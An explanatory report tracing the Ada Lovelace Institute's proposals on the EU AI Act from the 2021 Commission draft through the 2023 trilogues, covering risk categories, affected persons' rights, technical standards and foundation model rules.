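# The Ada Lovelace Institute and the EU AI Act, 2021–2024

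## What was the AI Act, and why did a British institute go to Brussels over it?

The AI Act is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few uses of AI outright, and companies must show that certain other systems meet set requirements before selling them. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed it on 21 April 2021, and it came into force on 1 August 2024. Governments, companies and campaign groups argued over the text for most of the three years in between. The Ada Lovelace Institute ("the Institute"), a British research body that had worked mainly on the UK, joined the argument in 2021 and opened a base in Brussels to do so.

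### Where the Institute came from

The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that pays for research on education, welfare and justice, founded the Institute in 2018 and funds it. It committed £5 million over five years. The Foundation had spent six months bringing together partners, including the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Wellcome Trust, the Alan Turing Institute (the UK's national institute for data science and AI) and techUK, the trade association for British technology companies. techUK (2018) welcomed the announcement in late March that year.

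The news that month was full of Cambridge Analytica, a firm that had allegedly misused Facebook data, and the first pedestrian death in a self-driving car crash. Colette Bowe, a trustee of the Foundation, said that public scrutiny of such technology often came only after something had gone wrong, and she wanted the Institute to start the conversation earlier. In September the Foundation appointed Sir Alan Wilson, the outgoing head of the Turing Institute, to lead an 18-month development phase (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2018). This long development phase is probably why the Institute sometimes dates its beginning to 2018 and sometimes to 2019.

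The Ada Lovelace Institute's stated mission is to ensure that data and AI work for people and society. It calls itself independent but also undertakes to represent people in debates where power is unequal, so its papers on the AI Act are both research and open advocacy. In 2021 two areas of its work, biometrics and algorithmic accountability, were directly relevant to the Commission's proposal. On biometrics, the technology that identifies people by their faces or other bodily features, the Institute published *Containing the canary in the AI coalmine*, a post on the gaps and risks in the draft's treatment of it. On algorithmic accountability, its researchers were studying algorithmic impact assessments, in which an organisation assesses and records what a system may do to people before releasing it. They had also looked at ways of giving the public a part in decisions about data.

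### What the Commission proposed

The best guide to the 2021 draft for a newcomer is *The EU AI Act* (Edwards, 2022), an explainer by Lilian Edwards, a Newcastle University professor who had worked on law and AI since 1985. She wrote it for readers who did not know the Act, above all policymakers in the UK and elsewhere in the world. The web version, *Expert explainer* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2022), is dated 8 April 2022. By then the Institute had already published 18 recommendations for changing the draft, which Computer Weekly dates to 31 March. Edwards's longer legal critique, *Expert opinion* (Edwards, 2022), came out the same day as the recommendations and was built around four problems.

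The Commission had two aims that can conflict. According to a European Parliament summary, it wanted AI systems to be safe and respect existing law on fundamental rights, and it wanted companies to have legal certainty and a single European market for those systems. To serve both aims, the Commission borrowed from product safety law. Under the New Legislative Framework, the EU's 2008 scheme for goods such as toys and machinery, a manufacturer checks its product against "essential requirements" set in law, attaches a CE mark, and can then sell the product in every member state. Public authorities mostly intervene afterwards, if the product turns out to be dangerous.

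In the AI version, the "provider" took the manufacturer's place. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The draft's second party was the "user", a term many readers have misunderstood. It meant whoever uses a system under their own authority, such as a council that installs fraud-detection software or an employer that installs a hiring tool. The final law calls this party the "deployer". The job applicant whose CV the tool sorts was neither a provider nor a user, and Edwards noted that the draft had no word for that person.

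Edwards used the hiring tool to show how far this departed from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Under the GDPR, a company that buys a hiring system from the vendor HireVue is the "data controller" and has the main duties. Under the draft AI Act, HireVue alone had to get the system assessed before selling it. The employer took over the provider's duties only if it substantially modified the system.

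How much a provider had to do depended on the system's intended use, which the Commission sorted into four bands:

| Band | Example | Consequence in the 2021 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring of citizens by a public authority | Ban |
| High risk | Software that sorts job applicants' CVs | Requirements to meet before sale, then monitoring |
| Limited risk | Chatbots | Duty to let people know they are dealing with a machine |
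| Minimal risk | Spam filters | Voluntary codes of conduct |

Nearly all of the Act's legal obligations applied to the high-risk category. This covered AI used in products that already had their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, and systems in eight listed areas: critical infrastructure, biometric identification, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. The Commission could later add uses within those areas, but not new areas.

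Suppose a firm sells CV-sorting software. Employment is on the list, so before the first sale the firm would have to set up a system for managing risks over the software's whole life, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Its training data would have to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", a standard that industry attacked as impossible and that Edwards expected legislators to soften. The firm would also have to write technical documentation, keep automatic logs, and design the software so that a person could notice when it was going wrong and overrule it. The system would then undergo a conformity assessment to check that all this was in place. Once it had passed and the firm had entered it in a database, the firm could sell it throughout the EU with a CE mark.

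In most cases the firm would carry out that check itself. The draft required an outside auditor, known as a "notified body", in only two situations: when existing safety law already demanded one for the product, and when the system was for biometric identification or categorisation and no official technical standard existed. Edwards thought it unlikely that such a standard would be missing.

Those standards mattered because the Act used general terms such as "human oversight", and engineers needed more specific instructions. The standards were to be written by CEN and CENELEC, two European bodies in which industry is strong and elected politicians have no seat. A provider that followed them would be legally presumed to have met the requirements. Providers could comply in other ways, but Edwards saw little reason why any would. Much of the Act's effect on people's rights therefore depended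 on standards that had not yet been written and that civil society groups would find hard to influence.

After the sale, enforcement passed to market surveillance authorities appointed by each member state. Providers had to report serious incidents to them within 15 days of learning about them. Users also had to monitor systems for problems, but they reported to the provider or distributor, not the authority. The authorities had strong formal powers. They could demand a provider's training data and source code and take a system off the market, and the highest fines were 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. A European AI Board would advise them but would not have the powers of a central regulator. Edwards wrote of "enforcement, if any", suggesting that she had little confidence in the arrangement.

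### How far the draft reached

The Commission defined AI so broadly, including machine learning, logic-based programs and statistical methods, that critics feared the law would cover much of modern software. Edwards considered this dispute "fairly academic" because the significant obligations applied only to systems on the narrowly defined high-risk list. She thought the Act was aimed mainly at AI in the public sector and law enforcement, rather than at the big technology companies, which the EU was dealing with in separate laws on online platforms.

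The bans were narrow too. The ban on social scoring left out private companies, and Edwards could not tell whether it would cover a council's system for scoring families by the risk of child neglect. The ban on facial recognition covered only real-time identification by police in publicly accessible places. Police could still use it there to look for a missing child, prevent a terrorist attack, or find a suspect in certain crimes that carry a sentence of at least three years. The ban did not apply to private security firms, though their use of such systems still counted as high-risk.

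Edwards' reading of the obligations is convincing, but the wide definition may have mattered for another reason, which she reports in her explainer. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius had warned that courts might treat the Act as "maximum harmonisation", meaning that member states could not add stricter rules of their own on anything within its scope. If so, the broad definition could prevent national parliaments from regulating a chatbot or a targeted advertising system, even though the Act itself placed almost no duties on it. The draft also did not properly provide for general-purpose AI, a gap that came to dominate the debate in 2023.

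### Why Brussels

In a post of 13 December 2021, *Three proposals to strengthen the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, the Ada Lovelace Institute explained that it had decided to widen its focus from the UK to EU regulation and now had a base in Brussels. It considered the Act globally significant because it was the first attempt anywhere at a comprehensive law on AI, and other governments, including the UK's, might copy it. The Act could set a good worldwide standard or become, in the post's words, "a harmful global model".

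Edwards also gave her British readers a more immediate reason. The Act would bind any provider that put an AI system on the EU market, wherever it was established, so British exporters would have to comply despite Brexit. But the UK would have no seat on the AI Board and, as a non-member, would probably have no vote on the standards. Edwards thought those standards might eventually become global, either through the International Organization for Standardization or because others adopted them.

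The draft set out the Act's legal reach, but the hope that other countries would imitate it was a forecast, which Edwards hedged. She wrote that the Act was likely to become a global standard, "or at least aspires to be". She also saw signs, in the debate over the UK's own version of the GDPR, that Britain might be moving away from European ideas of regulation. The Institute's public statements were bolder. In its press release on the 18 recommendations, Imogen Parker, an associate director, spoke of "historic impact far beyond its legal jurisdiction". The Institute needed something like that larger claim to justify going to Brussels, because it was concerned with people in general more than with exporters.

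The timing was good. The European Parliament had just ended a long dispute over which committees would handle the proposal by assigning it jointly to those for the internal market and for civil liberties, and detailed work on amendments was only beginning. The Institute took the joint assignment as a sign that members would treat AI as a matter of rights as well as trade.

The Institute announced on its home page, in a copy archived on 22 October 2021, that Edwards was joining as part-time Expert Legal Adviser. She was on partial secondment from Newcastle in 2021–22 to lead the Institute's work on the future of global AI regulation. She helped to develop the December post and then wrote both the explainer and the legal critique behind the 18 recommendations, so her agreement with the Institute is not independent support for its position.

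The December post contained three proposals:

- Legislators should regulate AI over its whole life, with duties for those who adapt and deploy a system as well as for the provider who first sells it.
- People whom AI systems affect should have a say in the standards and assessments, and a right to complain when a system harms them.
- The risk categories should rest on clear criteria that courts can review, take account of harm to groups and to society, and stay open to additions.

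The Institute acknowledged other groups' work on these demands. It noted that 115 civil society organisations had recently published recommendations for the Act, praised the European Consumer Organisation's plan for a right to redress, and said it would build on some of those ideas. The presence of one of these demands in the final law therefore doesn't by itself show the Institute's influence.

In March 2022 the Ada Lovelace Institute's *People, risk and the unique requirements of AI*, the briefing containing the 18 recommendations, described the institute as "based in the UK and Brussels". The institute was open about wanting to change the law. It describes the job of Connor Dunlop, its European Public Policy Lead in Brussels, as running its "influencing and engagement strategy" on AI regulation in Europe. Dunlop previously worked in EU public affairs, where he led his team's work on the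 AI Act.

### From proposal to law

An EU law of this kind needs the agreement of the Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, which represents the national governments. Each settles its own position on the Commission's draft. Their negotiators then meet the Commission in closed talks called trilogues to produce a common text, and both institutions vote on it.

In April 2022, Edwards expected the Parliament to vote that November, the trilogues to begin in December, and the Act to become law in the first half of 2023. The Council settled its position in December 2022, but the Parliament did not settle its own until June 2023. By then, the release of ChatGPT had changed what the two sides were arguing about. The trilogues ran from June to December 2023 and ended with three days of almost continuous talks.

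Most of the dates in the table come from the Council of the EU's *Timeline* and the European Parliament's running file on the law, *Artificial intelligence act*. The exact dates of the Parliament's negotiating position and the ambassadors' vote come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission publishes its proposal |
| 6 December 2022 | Council adopts its negotiating position |
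| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its negotiating position |
| 9 December 2023 | Parliament and Council reach a political deal |
| 2 February 2024 | Member states' ambassadors approve the final text |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament passes the Act |
| 21 May 2024 | Council gives final approval |
| 13 June 2024 | Presidents of the two institutions sign the Act |
| 12 July 2024 | Publication in the EU's Official Journal |
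| 1 August 2024 | Entry into force |

The European Parliament passed the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to *Artificial Intelligence Act*, its press release from the day of the vote. The bans took effect six months after the Act entered into force, and the high-risk requirements were to follow later. In June 2026 the Council approved an amendment that delayed those requirements further, to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as CV-sorting software and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The amendment was published on 24 July 2026, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's online register of legislation.

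## What did Edwards and the Institute want changed in the draft?

The Institute published two papers on 31 March 2022. In one, Edwards criticised the whole design of the draft, writing for governments outside the EU as well as for EU institutions. In the other, the Institute wrote for the people amending the text and mostly limited itself to changes they could still make.

### Edwards's objections to the design

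Edwards blamed most of the draft's faults on the New Legislative Framework. A dishwasher's manufacturer knows best how to make it safe, so a product safety law can reasonably place most duties on the manufacturer before the product is sold. She argued that AI is different because a system may change as it takes in new data, several organisations may have helped to build it, and how the customer uses it may matter as much as the original design. For instance, human oversight works only if the employer or council running the system carries it out, yet the draft put the main duty on the provider.

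Her most detailed example is a chain of four parties:

1. An academic puts an algorithm online, free of charge, that trains models in a new and efficient way.
2. A start-up uses the algorithm in a free machine-learning service, which produces a trained model.
3. A cloud company builds the model into software that it sells.
4. A government department buys the software to run a public service.

If the department uses it to decide who gets a benefit, the system becomes high-risk, because access to essential services was on the high-risk list. But this happens only at the fourth step. Someone then has to certify that the system meets the requirements, including those on training data, which may have come from suppliers all over the world. The academic, the start-up and the cloud company can each say they never intended a high-risk use, which matters because the draft categorised systems by their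 intended purpose.

If the department is merely a "user", it has few duties, and nobody has certified the system. If its new use counts as a "substantial modification", the department becomes the provider and takes on all the duties. But it may lack access to the model or the data, technical staff to test them, and a licence that lets it alter the software.

The department could refuse to buy unless the seller opened up its data. Edwards thought such terms highly unlikely, though she gave no evidence, and a government has more bargaining power than most customers. But the department still might not get the data, because it has a contract only with the cloud company, which may never have seen the start-up's data either. Edwards wanted providers and deployers to share responsibility, above all for general-purpose systems such as OpenAI's language model GPT-3.

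The benefit claimant at the end of this chain had no rights under the draft. Claimants had no say when a provider certified its system or when the standards bodies decided what certification involved, and they had no way to complain afterwards. Edwards considered the lack of a way to complain the most important gap. Under the GDPR, she argued, complaints from individuals and activists had mattered as much to enforcement as the regulators had. Borrowing from consumer law, she proposed an EU ombudsman who would collect complaints from different countries, look for patterns, and pass the worst to a regulator or court as "super-complaints".

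The EU's data protection authorities (EDPB) and its data protection supervisor (EDPS) had already called the draft's omission of the individual a "blind spot" in their *Joint Opinion 5/2021* of June 2021. In November 2021, more than a hundred organisations complained in an open letter that the draft offered neither individual nor collective redress, according to Computer Weekly's *EU Act ‘must empower those affected by AI systems to take action’*.

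Edwards also called the draft's risk categories arbitrary. The Commission had listed the banned and high-risk systems without giving criteria that a court could review, so she saw the lists as political compromises. The Council of the EU (2021) added digital infrastructure to the high-risk list in its November 2021 draft. Edwards noted that it had also added insurance, with little or no explanation, but left out emotion recognition, which many people consider unscientific. There was a case for including insurance, since the EDPB and EDPS had named the setting of premiums as a gap. But when no reason is given for an entry, it is hard to argue later that a similar system should be added.

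The European Commission replied that a fixed list serves legal certainty because a company only has to check whether its product is on it. Its *Explanatory Memorandum* to the draft names legal certainty as an aim. Edwards suggested that providers instead classify their own systems by criteria, ideally with an outside body certifying the result. She conceded that providers might game such a test or be too optimistic, and that outside audit would add cost and delay.

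The Institute's version of the idea deals with the objection better. The Institute wanted the Commission to apply the criteria itself and explain how it had classified each system. Companies would still have a list to check, and courts could review the Commission's reasons. Regulators continued to worry about the risk of gaming. In January 2026 the same two data protection bodies asked the EU to keep registration duties even for systems classed as "not high-risk", as Mondaq's *EDPB, EDPS Issue Joint Opinion on Simplifying AI Rule Implementation* reports.

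### Should someone assess the effect on rights before release?

Edwards counted 80 mentions of fundamental rights in the Commission's proposal. But only three articles in the chapter on high-risk systems referred to them, mostly in passing, and none covered freedom of thought or due process. Search engines, content moderation and most targeted advertising were not on the high-risk list, so even those articles did not apply to them. She called the draft a step backwards from the GDPR, which requires data protection impact assessments. That goes too far, because the GDPR would continue to apply alongside the new law, and Edwards wrote elsewhere in the paper that GDPR assessments cover only certain kinds of risky processing.

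Edwards proposed a fundamental rights impact assessment before an AI system's release. The assessors would ask whether the system worked, whether anyone needed it, and how it might affect the environment, individuals and groups. Groups mattered because an algorithm can sort people in ways that match no category in discrimination law. The assessors would also have to consult affected people and publish the result. Edwards suggested a standing citizens' panel under the European AI Board for the consultation. She also considered social media, but worried about trolling and about privileged voices dominating the discussion.

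Edwards admitted that all this would be expensive, and joked that the proposal seemed to need an impact assessment of its own. Assessing every AI system would create uncertainty for investors and customers, and deployers would find the cost harder to bear than providers would. Outside certification would add to the cost. Some of the work would duplicate existing checks, and companies might move to countries with laxer rules.

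Her answer to the last worry is good. The Act would bind anyone selling into the EU, so moving abroad would not help, although some companies might give up the European market. On cost, she replied that early warnings could save developers money, and that the expense had to be weighed against public trust, which makes people more willing to use AI. She gave no figures for either claim. The Commission had also appealed to trust to support its own lighter rules, so appealing to trust does not establish how much assessment is enough.

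It seems easier to defend a cheaper arrangement in which the provider would assess its own system before release and outsiders would audit it afterwards, on a schedule or when something went wrong. The Institute was looking into this in its work with the NHS AI Lab, part of Britain's health service. Edwards also thought the law could give companies a reason to take the assessment seriously by tying their liability for harm to whether they had done it properly.

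Another way to save money was to make the Act cover less software. European Digital Rights (EDRi) and Access Now, two digital rights groups, opposed limiting it to machine learning. In their support, Edwards cites SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting benefits fraud that caused a scandal without using advanced machine learning. But Veale and Borgesius warned that a wide scope could block stricter national laws. Edwards leaned towards a narrower Act with separate laws for particular sectors, though such a law would have to be passed before it could cover a future system like SyRI.

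Edwards called the dispute over the definition academic in her explainer, but it would have practical consequences if legislators adopted her own proposal, because any software covered by the definition might then need a rights assessment.

A flow chart in the PDF of Edwards's *Regulating AI in Europe* (2022) sets out her full process: classify the system, assess its impact, certify it against the essential requirements, and only then release it, with outside audits at two points. She wrote that adopting this would probably mean scrapping the chapter on high-risk systems, and that it was too late for the EU to do so but not for other countries. She also recommended impact assessments "with some hesitancy", because they make nobody accountable unless a regulator or the public can act on them.

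### The 18 recommendations

The Ada Lovelace Institute's recommendations follow the order of the draft's chapters, but they have three themes: the people AI affects, the meaning of risk, and how to divide duties between the organisations that build a system and those that use it.

The two stated priorities are recommendation 1, which would add "affected persons" to the Act's definitions, and recommendation 16, which would give them remedies. An affected person would be anyone ultimately affected, directly or indirectly, by the deployment of an AI system, such as a student whose final grade the system decides. This is broader than the GDPR's "data subject", because it includes people whose personal data the system never uses. It may be too broad, because the Institute did not propose a limit, and a shop that loses customers to a rival with better pricing software is arguably affected "indirectly".

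Under recommendation 16, affected persons could complain to the national market surveillance authority and, where relevant, go to court. They could also bring collective actions and would have a right to more information than the GDPR gives them. Among smaller changes to support this, the Act would replace the misleading term "user" with "deployer". Providers would also have to make all high-risk systems transparent to affected persons, and the authorities would get enough resources to handle complaints.

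The Institute wanted legislators to consider risks to society and the environment as well as to individuals. It also wanted the Commission to be able to add new categories to the high-risk list, not just new uses within the existing eight areas. The public would be able to suggest additions, and the Commission would have to give a reasoned reply.

The Institute also wanted to abolish the limited-risk band and move its three kinds of system (chatbots, deep fakes and emotion recognition) into higher-risk bands. It gave reasons for moving deep fakes, which can spread misinformation, and emotion recognition, but not for moving chatbots. It is hard to see why a shop's customer-service bot should face the same requirements as software that sorts job applicants.

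The Institute's widest proposed changes to the bans concerned biometrics. The draft restricted live facial recognition by police in public places. The Institute wanted to extend the ban to identification after the event, to private and online spaces, and to private companies. It gave the example of Clearview AI, which helps police match photographs of unknown people to images taken from the internet. The draft would have treated this as "post" identification. The Institute also wanted to ban emotion recognition and systems that sort people by their bodily features, some of which are claimed to detect sexuality or criminality from a face. It compared such claims to phrenology.

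The Institute found the case for a complete ban on recognising people in public places persuasive, but it proposed a fallback in case legislators insisted on exceptions, such as the search for a missing child. Anyone wanting to use a system in the banned category would have to pass a "reinforced proportionality test". EU courts already ask whether a measure that limits a right has a basis in law, serves its aim, is necessary, and goes no further than it must. The reinforced test would also require weighing harm to groups, society and the environment. A public body would have to authorise each use and make its decision public.

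The Institute wanted a clear line between complete bans and bans with exceptions, but it did not list what belonged in each category. It left open the possibility of moving emotion recognition to the category with exceptions if evidence of its benefits emerged.

Another recommendation was to strengthen the bans on manipulation, partly by protecting other vulnerable people besides the young and the disabled. The Council of the EU had already extended that protection to people in a vulnerable social or economic situation four months before the Institute published.

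The Institute proposed assigning AI systems to risk categories by their "reasonably foreseeable purpose" instead of their "intended purpose". Providers would then have to consider likely uses beyond those in their sales material. A deployer's use beyond what was foreseeable would count as a substantial modification, and the deployer would take over the provider's duties. This would help with the chain Edwards described, because a cloud company that sells to governments could be expected to foresee its software being used to decide benefits.

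The Institute illustrated the change with BakeryScan, a Japanese system that recognises cakes and bread at the till and could also identify cancer cells. According to the Institute's source, CES's *The AI Pastry Scanner That's Now Fighting Cancer*, a doctor in Kyoto saw the system on the news in 2017 and noticed that some cancer cells looked like pastries. ArtsJournal's *How A Japanese AI Used In Bakeries Ended Up Fighting Cancer* (2021) reports that the doctor then contacted the manufacturer, which agreed to develop a version for pathologists.

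This is a poor example. The medical use was a surprise, so "reasonably foreseeable" would not have covered it, and "intended purpose" would have been enough because the manufacturer made the medical version itself. Edwards gives a better example, a facial recognition system that its developer could sell either to control entry to prisons or to watch shoppers. Even there, a judgement about what someone should have foreseen is harder to check than a written purpose, although the Institute said the new wording would give companies more clarity.

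Finally, the Institute wanted deployers to carry out regular "impact evaluations" of high-risk systems, with the provider's help and at intervals set by the Commission. A facial recognition system can pass a laboratory test for bias and still produce discriminatory results on new data or when used by police who already stop some groups more often. The Institute said in a press release, *‘Globally significant’ AI Act must recognise those affected by AI* (2022), that high-risk systems faced requirements only before deployment. That was an overstatement, because the draft also required monitoring and incident reports after sale, but it did not require anyone to find out regularly how a system was affecting people. The Institute called its proposal novel and said it still needed to gather evidence on how to make the evaluations work.

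### Where the two papers differ

The Institute left out most of Edwards's new institutions and nearly all of her checks before release.

| Question | Edwards | The Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Who hears complaints? | A national regulator, an EU ombudsman, or both | Market surveillance authorities and national courts |
| How does the public take part? | Citizens' panels and civil society groups | Civil society groups in standard-setting, and public suggestions for the high-risk list |
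| Who certifies a high-risk system? | An outside body, unless audits after release do the job as well | No change to the draft |
| When does someone assess its wider effects? | Before release, possibly with later audits | At regular intervals after release |

The Institute's choices made its proposals easier to add to the existing text but left a weakness in its second priority. The Institute wanted complaints to go to national authorities, which Edwards feared would have too little money and might fall under the influence of the industry they supervised. The Institute's request for more resources addressed the lack of money but not the risk of industry influence.

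### The follow-up on standards

In Recommendation 17, the Institute asked for civil society groups to help write the technical standards and for the Commission to review them before anyone used them. It returned to the subject on 30 March 2023 with *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), which examined whether the standards could protect people's rights at all and whether civil society could make up for their shortcomings.

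She analysed the draft law and interviewed seven people in the spring of 2022. Most sat on, or worked with, the CEN and CENELEC committee responsible for the Act, and they included employees of Huawei and Ernst & Young as well as trade union and consumer representatives. In June 2022 she held an online workshop for 25 people, but fewer than half answered the poll questions. The sample was small partly because the committee does not publish its members' names, and most of those she could identify declined to talk. The committee's work had also barely begun. The Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab funded the project.

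Her main finding is that the committee did not want the job legislators were giving it. The draft AI Act asked for an "appropriate level of accuracy" and an "acceptable" level of risk to rights, whereas an EU law on boats can set a noise limit in decibels and leave engineers to meet it. The committee's experts did not feel entitled to decide what "appropriate" and "acceptable" meant, and planned to write standards about procedures and documentation instead.

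James Davenport, a computer scientist on the committee, gave the example of hiring software. A programmer has to choose whether a shortlist should contain equal numbers of men and women or reflect the proportions among the applicants. Davenport knew of no British or EU law that settled the question.

Galvagna also found that civil society groups had great difficulty taking part. Writing a standard takes two to five years and up to ten hours a month from each participant, and a group that misses meetings loses influence. None of the groups polled at the workshop met the conditions for EU funding. Chiara Giovannini of ANEC, which represents consumers, recalled six years of work on one standard that changed a single line. In another case, industry representatives kept existing surface temperatures for household appliances despite evidence from burns hospitals that they were unsafe. Part of the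 difficulty is inherent in standards work. An industry participant said that even companies are lucky to get one to three lines into a final text.

These findings weaken recommendation 17. More civil society members could notice problems and counter commercial interests, but they could not get an answer from a committee that refused to make political choices. Galvagna therefore made two sets of proposals. To help groups take part, she suggested extending EU funding to more categories of organisation, giving more grants to individuals, and creating a central hub for training and information. To settle the political questions, she suggested that where the standards fell short, the Commission consult more widely and then write its own "common specifications". Alternatively, the EU could set up a benchmarking institute to work out how to measure risks to rights and how much risk is acceptable.

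She also asked whether the EU should rely on standards for this purpose at all. A month later CEPS (2023), a Brussels think tank, likewise called for more civil society participation and doubted that CEN and CENELEC could finish the standards in the two years they were likely to have.

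## How did the Institute's demands change in 2023, after ChatGPT?

In 2022 the Institute focused mostly on the employers and councils that use AI and the people they use it on. In 2023 it turned to the few companies that train the models everyone else builds on, and began to ask for much more checking before release.

### A model with no intended use

A general-purpose model such as GPT-3 has no single intended use, so it did not fit the Commission's risk categories. Edwards pointed out in April 2022 that the provider of such a model might therefore have no duties under the high-risk rules. The customer might have none either, because using the model as its maker intended, for example to turn text into speech, was arguably not a "substantial modification". (A firm that built a CV-sorter on GPT-3 and sold it under its own name would still have counted as a provider.)

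The Council first responded in its November 2021 text with a new Article 52a, which freed the model's maker from the high-risk duties and put them on whoever "integrates" the model into a product, even without changing it. As in Edwards's chain of four parties, the duties would often fall on someone who could do little about the model's faults. Edwards proposed joint responsibility, with the downstream party given access to the training and testing data. She expected Article 52a to change before the Act became law.

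The Council settled its position in December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The new text restored duties for the makers of any model that might be used in a high-risk system. But under Article 4c, makers could avoid those duties if their instructions ruled out all high-risk uses.

### Who controls a released model?

The Institute published a post by Küspert, Moës and Dunlop (2023), *The value chain of general-purpose AI*, on its website in February 2023, with a note that the views were the authors' own. They wrote that who along the chain has the power to correct a model depends on how the developer releases it, and they described two main release routes.

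Suppose a firm wants to build a tool for marking school essays. If an AI developer offers its model through an API (application programming interface), the model stays on the developer's servers. The firm sends each essay there and gets a mark back. The developer can watch for misuse, cut off a customer and improve the model over time, but the firm may have little ability to test or retrain it. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 this way.

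If the developer releases the model as open source, the firm can download a copy, inspect its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and, with enough computing power, change them. The developer no longer controls what happens to the model. Stability AI and RunwayML released the image generator Stable Diffusion this way.

Küspert and colleagues saw a difficult trade-off between offering a model through an API and releasing it openly. An API allows more safeguards but leaves control with the most powerful companies. Open release lets more people study and improve a model, but had already led to sexist and racist outputs and to lawsuits over copyright. They wanted the same requirements for design, quality and reliability in both cases, with differences only in the methods of compliance and enforcement. They thought different requirements would distort the market, and that developers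 might soon find other ways to sell their models.

Applying the rules equally is difficult because a developer that no longer controls the copies of its model can do little to meet a duty to fix faults after release. For the rules to be equal in practice, most of them have to apply before release, and the Institute's demands moved in that direction later in 2023.

The Institute also published *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), a paper on the wider problem written mainly for British policymakers. Brown argued that information about a system must pass down the chain to those who deploy it, and that deployers need a way to report problems back up to whoever can fix them.

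### The briefing for the trilogues

Article 28b of the Parliament's June 2023 text put duties directly on providers of foundation models, however the models were released. Providers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, check their data sources, and give those building on the model enough documentation to comply with the Act themselves.

The Institute wanted the final law to include all of Article 28b and to go further. It set out its demands in *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023), a briefing for the trilogue negotiators that is dated October on its cover and September in its text. Much of the briefing supports the Parliament's version of the Act, so the table separates what the Parliament had already proposed from what the Institute added.

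| Subject | Parliament's text | The Institute's addition |
|---|---|---|
| Information for regulators | Details of training data, in-house tests and environmental impact | Notice at the start of a large training run, with data on computing power and capabilities |
| Checks before sale | Testing by the provider, with independent experts involved | Certification by an outside body |
| Release | No stages | Limited access first, with full release delayed or blocked if serious problems appear |
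| Open source | Foundation models covered on every release route | Power for the AI Office to exempt models that serve the public |
| AI Office | A central EU body that monitors AI and coordinates investigations | Funding on the scale of aviation or medicines regulation, partly from a levy on developers |
| Measurement | Work with measurement authorities on benchmarks | A separate benchmarking institute |
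| Affected persons | Rights assessments before deployment, and remedies | A standing citizens' panel to advise the AI Office |

The largest addition in 2023 was a demand for outside certification. In 2022 the Institute had not asked for changes to the draft's certification rules, and had asked for assessment only after release. Now it wanted a notified body to examine each foundation model before sale, with full access to the model through an API and to its data. The developer would have to prove that the model was safe. The Institute also supported the Parliament's rights assessment before deployment. Edwards had proposed outside certification, early rights assessments and a citizens' panel in March 2022, and the Institute had now moved closer to her position on all three.

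The Institute said research had "consistently" found self-assessments and contracted audits to be worse than accredited or government ones. It cited a review of studies on the independence of financial auditors and a paper on how competition corrupts business practices. This is reasonable evidence that auditors are lenient with clients who pay them, but it also counts against the Institute's plan, because under EU product law the manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body.

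Staged release was meant to avoid a repeat of ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users while OpenAI was still calling it a test version. A small group would use a new model first, under limits on how they could change or copy it. Open-source release could follow once the regulator was satisfied with how the developer handled risk.

The Institute called Article 4c a "dangerous loophole" because a standard disclaimer would pass responsibility to firms without the means to deal with the risks. It did not mention that, under the Council's text, a provider had to exclude high-risk uses in good faith and act on any misuse it discovered. But a regulator would have had to show that the provider had good reason to expect such misuse, which is difficult without knowing much about the model.

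The Institute was less definite about which models needed the strictest rules. It listed possible criteria, such as training costs, computing power, the number of high-risk systems built on a model, and a threshold of 45 million users, about a tenth of the EU's population. It thought it safest to let the AI Office decide, and to review any thresholds every 12 months.

The Institute expected the AI Office to need far more money than Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, which had revenue of £140 million and more than 1,000 staff. It also wanted vetted outside researchers to test models by trying to make them misbehave, with legal protection against retaliation by the developer. Galvagna had already suggested the benchmarking institute.

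The Institute opposed a "filter" that both the Parliament and the Council wanted to add, which would let some systems in a high-risk area, such as employment, escape the requirements. The Parliament would have exempted systems that posed no significant risk, and the Council those whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. The Institute objected that companies would be judging their own products. It preferred the Commission's original list of high-risk uses, though it had criticised that list in 2022 for lacking clear criteria, and suggested that the AI Office could remove a use once there was evidence that it was harmless.

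### What did the 51 experts support?

In the briefing, the Institute proposed that the AI Office have permanent groups of developers and others who could give it quick feedback. It also proposed that the Office record incidents and near misses, including those reported by whistleblowers and affected people. According to the briefing, 96% of 51 experts supported "these mechanisms".

The footnote leads to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), a report on British policy. The original source is almost certainly *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), a survey with the same number of respondents from the same kinds of organisation. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) The researchers invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere, and 51 replied.

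The researchers asked how far respondents agreed with statements about what companies developing AGI should do, not what powers or committees a regulator should have. Someone may think that OpenAI should report its accidents without wanting a permanent group of developers inside an EU office. The researchers also chose people for their expertise and availability, so the percentage cannot safely be applied to experts in general. The survey is therefore weak evidence for the Institute's proposals, though they may still be good.

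### Lessons from aviation and medicine

The Institute argued that other industries already manage complex and dangerous technology in the way it proposed for AI. It made the comparison in the trilogue briefing and again in its *Lessons from relevant sectors for AI safety* (2023), published around the time of Britain's AI Safety Summit.

The Institute's main example from aviation was a system for recording incidents and recommending ways to prevent them. In its briefing, the Institute credited this system with helping to create a safety culture that cut the risk of death by 83% between 1998 and 2008. It did not separate the effect of reporting from that of better aircraft or training. Even if reporting accounts for much of the drop, the figure supports the demand for incident records, not the demand for certification before sale.

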